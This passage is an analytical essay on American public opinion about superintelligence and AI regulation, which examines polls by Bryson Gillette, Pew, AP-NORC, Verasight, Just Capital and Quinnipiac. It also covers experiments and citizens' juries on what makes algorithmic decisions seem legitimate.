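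*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects objections to the statement, which he had signed. One reader asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of its conditions. Probably none had, because people usually come to accept an invention by using it. That is a good reason not to require public approval for ordinary products, but it is a weaker reason when people might be unable to withdraw the technology.

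The policy analyst Dean Ball worried about how a ban on superintelligence would be enforced. As Mowshowitz understands Ball's argument, stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power, which would be worse. Mowshowitz doubts that these are the only options. But whoever enforced the ban would also need a good claim to that power, and a majority in an American poll could not give them that claim over the rest of the world.

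### The poll published with the statement

The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted companies either never to build superhuman AI or to wait for proof that people could control it safely. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible".

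The 64% combines two different answers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that 30% chose "never", which leaves about 34% who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe. Good enough containment might persuade the 34%. The 30% may think that superhuman AI would be wrong however safe it was, or that nobody could ever make it safe, and the poll doesn't distinguish between these views. Neither answer mentions public consent, the statement's second condition, so the poll doesn't show whether people want it.

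The institute describes the 5% as those who support the status quo, and its president, Max Tegmark, said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because Bryson Gillette counted 16% as "bought in", a group that also includes people who would let companies develop the technology through normal business processes. About 11% accepted something close to the present arrangement without wanting maximum speed, and another 16% were ambiguous. Still, opponents outnumbered supporters four to one.

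The respondents had also read that many researchers expect superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks" while proponents promise "enormous benefits". This description is fairly balanced, but most people had probably never thought about superhuman AI in those terms.

Bryson Gillette then asked about particular risks. Sixty-six per cent said that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop it, and 65% said the same about power concentrating in whoever creates it. Perfect containment would prevent loss of control but could make the concentration of power worse. The public seems to care about both, but all six risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%, which suggests that many respondents agreed with whatever risk they were shown. Making them choose between risks would have been more informative.

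### Polls by other organisations

Other polls also find that most adults think AI is advancing too fast. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of American adults held this view in February 2026, while 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports almost the same figure, 64%, from a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC. The figure was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

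Someone can think AI is moving too fast because it is dangerous, because it threatens their job or because nobody asked them, and a question about pace doesn't separate these reasons. Questions about policy often don't either. In the Wall Street Journal's 2026 poll, for example, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, as Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. Three other polls are Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which dates from September.

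| Poll | Result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 (1,509 adults) | 67% favour pausing AI that outperforms humans at most tasks until regulations are stronger | Whether the regulations should address safety, jobs or power |
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | 63% favour a pause in AI development and data centre construction | Which of the two people want to pause |
| Just Capital, August 2026 (1,000 adults) | 72% favour pausing or slowing development to evaluate each model more carefully | Whether they would accept a model that passed |
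| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 86% favour independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Whether meeting the standards would be enough |

The Journal's wording matters because people oppose data centres for reasons that have little to do with AI models. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier poll from March of 1,397 adults, found that 65% opposed building a data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use.

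Austin cites the 86% who support safety standards as evidence that officials have ignored the will of the people. The figure is good evidence that the public wants standards but weak evidence that it wants democratic control, because a person could support standards and still be happy for experts to make every decision.

### The reasons people give

Some pollsters ask for reasons, and their results partly support the view that safety is what matters most. Just Capital asked supporters of a pause which concern they most wanted addressed:

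- 21% said data privacy and security
- 20% said safety, losing control or AI causing harm
- 16% said accuracy and reliability
- 10% said job losses
- 10% said society's overreliance on AI
- 23% named nothing specific

About three-quarters of those who named something chose privacy and security, safety, or accuracy. If most people think this way, a developer that fixed those problems would remove most of the opposition, and treating legitimacy as a separate question would matter less in practice.

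There are reasons to be cautious about Just Capital's results. Its survey described the pause as a chance to evaluate models more carefully, which would appeal most to people worried about safety, and its online sample was not randomly selected. "Privacy" can also mean more than security. The Royal Free's patients had a privacy complaint even though DeepMind kept their records in locked cages. Excluding the privacy category, 36% of supporters of the pause named safety or accuracy, and 20% named jobs or overreliance.

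In September, Quinnipiac University found that 52% of Americans worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Sandboxing mostly addresses the worry about autonomous agents. Access control addresses misuse by criminals, but not misuse by a government or company that is authorized to use the system. Respondents may well have had companies in mind too, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI firms.

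Labow reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many want it to prioritise protecting American workers. A model that always stayed within its limits could still replace a large part of an office's staff.

People agree less about who should decide. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk, but 49% would give the government the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety. Another 16% would give the company the final say, and 35% are not sure. In a Just Capital survey that offered more choices for who should monitor AI, the most popular, a federal agency like the one that approves drugs, got only 23%. Many Americans would apparently rather not leave the decision to companies but have no settled view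 of who should make it.

### Assuming that the system works

To find out whether safety is enough for people to accept an AI system, pollsters have to ask them to assume the system is safe. Quinnipiac University came close in March, when it asked how people would want their medical scans read if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human.

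This is weaker evidence than it looks that performance does not settle acceptance, because much of it has a simpler explanation. Two readers can catch each other's mistakes, so a patient who cares only about accuracy might sensibly ask for both. Others may not have believed the premise. The 14% are stronger evidence, because they chose the reader they had just been told was worse.

In the same poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program directly supervised them, assigning tasks and schedules. Respondents were not told how well the program worked, so some may have imagined a bad one. On military uses, 51% opposed using AI to select targets and 36% supported it, but the public split 45% to 44% on surveillance for security purposes.

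### Experiments on process and outcome

Experiments can separate motives that polls mix together. In a factorial vignette study, researchers randomly vary the features of a decision across short descriptions, and participants rate the descriptions they read. Comparing the ratings shows how much each feature affects them.

Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman used this method in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2023). They varied the importance of a company's decision, the data behind it, the outcome and how the company governed its algorithm. Good outcomes made decisions seem more legitimate, but notices and impact statements generally did not. An appeal process partly made up for a bad outcome. But when the algorithm relied on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or race, neither a good outcome nor an appeal could make up for it.

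This supports keeping the two questions apart and agrees with Abiri's account of recognition, in which people look for reasons they can follow and a way to challenge a decision. It also counts against a lot of current practice, because an agency that publishes an impact statement should not expect the public to trust it more if such statements make no difference to how people see a decision.

*Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin's companion study of public policy decisions, found that human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate even when they were likely to produce significant errors. The effect was greatest for highly consequential decisions such as parole. Public acceptance therefore does not prove that a system is good, since oversight can increase acceptance without removing the likely errors.

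Outcomes mattered more in other experiments. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu found in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than the drop in ratings when people were told that the algorithm was very biased against particular groups. A claimant whose payments continue may therefore think the fraud-scoring model is fair because it decided in their favour, which would not persuade the claimants it wrongly flagged.

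One remedy is to study "losers' consent", the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result, as *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) does. Participants reported whether they would respect and adhere to decisions they disagreed with, and whether they felt heard. These questions measure legitimacy much more closely than asking whether people liked the outcome.

People also disagree about what a fair purpose is. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,193 participants read about algorithms that recommend whom to interview for a job or release on bail. Some read that the algorithm ignored group membership, others that it favoured historically privileged groups, and others that it favoured marginalised ones. Participants across the political spectrum liked the neutral version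 and condemned the one that favoured privileged groups. Liberals rated the version that favoured marginalised groups about as highly as the neutral one, while conservatives rated it about as badly as the one that favoured privileged groups. Making the algorithm more secure or accurate would not resolve that disagreement.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in 2020 about political decisions in the European Union. Participants saw no difference in the quality of the process or its results whether politicians decided alone or with an AI system, but they tended to regard an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate. Having a responsible human involved seems to matter a great deal.

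None of these experiments varied containment itself. A researcher could do so by describing the benefits agency's model with weak or strong security, and with or without a law that authorises scoring everybody. Suppose 30% of people accepted the version with neither, 50% accepted it with strong security alone, 45% with the law alone and 65% with both. Strong security would then raise acceptance by 20 percentage points and the law by 15, whether or not the other was present. If the law instead added almost nothing once security was strong, that would be good evidence that the public cares mainly about safety.

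### Informed opinion

Many people answering these surveys know little about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of 5,154 adults said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents averaged 48% when judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, roughly what they would have got by guessing. Daily users were much more confident but scored 49%.

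Deliberative exercises try to solve this by giving a small group of ordinary people time, evidence and experts to question. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues organised two citizens' juries in Britain, described in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors chose between more accurate AI systems and systems that could better explain their decisions, in two medical settings and two others.

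In medical settings such as stroke diagnosis, most jurors preferred accuracy and were willing to give up an explanation for it. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy, partly because explanations help people spot bias and help rejected applicants do better next time. The 36 jurors are too few to represent a country, but they considered the question for a week. Their answer is more useful than a single percentage because it suggests that a good result is nearly enough for some decisions and not for others.

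In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most thought it acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations to improve their answers, and to behave like humans, as long as users were informed. That condition concerns consent, and a secure server would not meet it. But Meta sponsored the forum, and the participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether the company should offer them.
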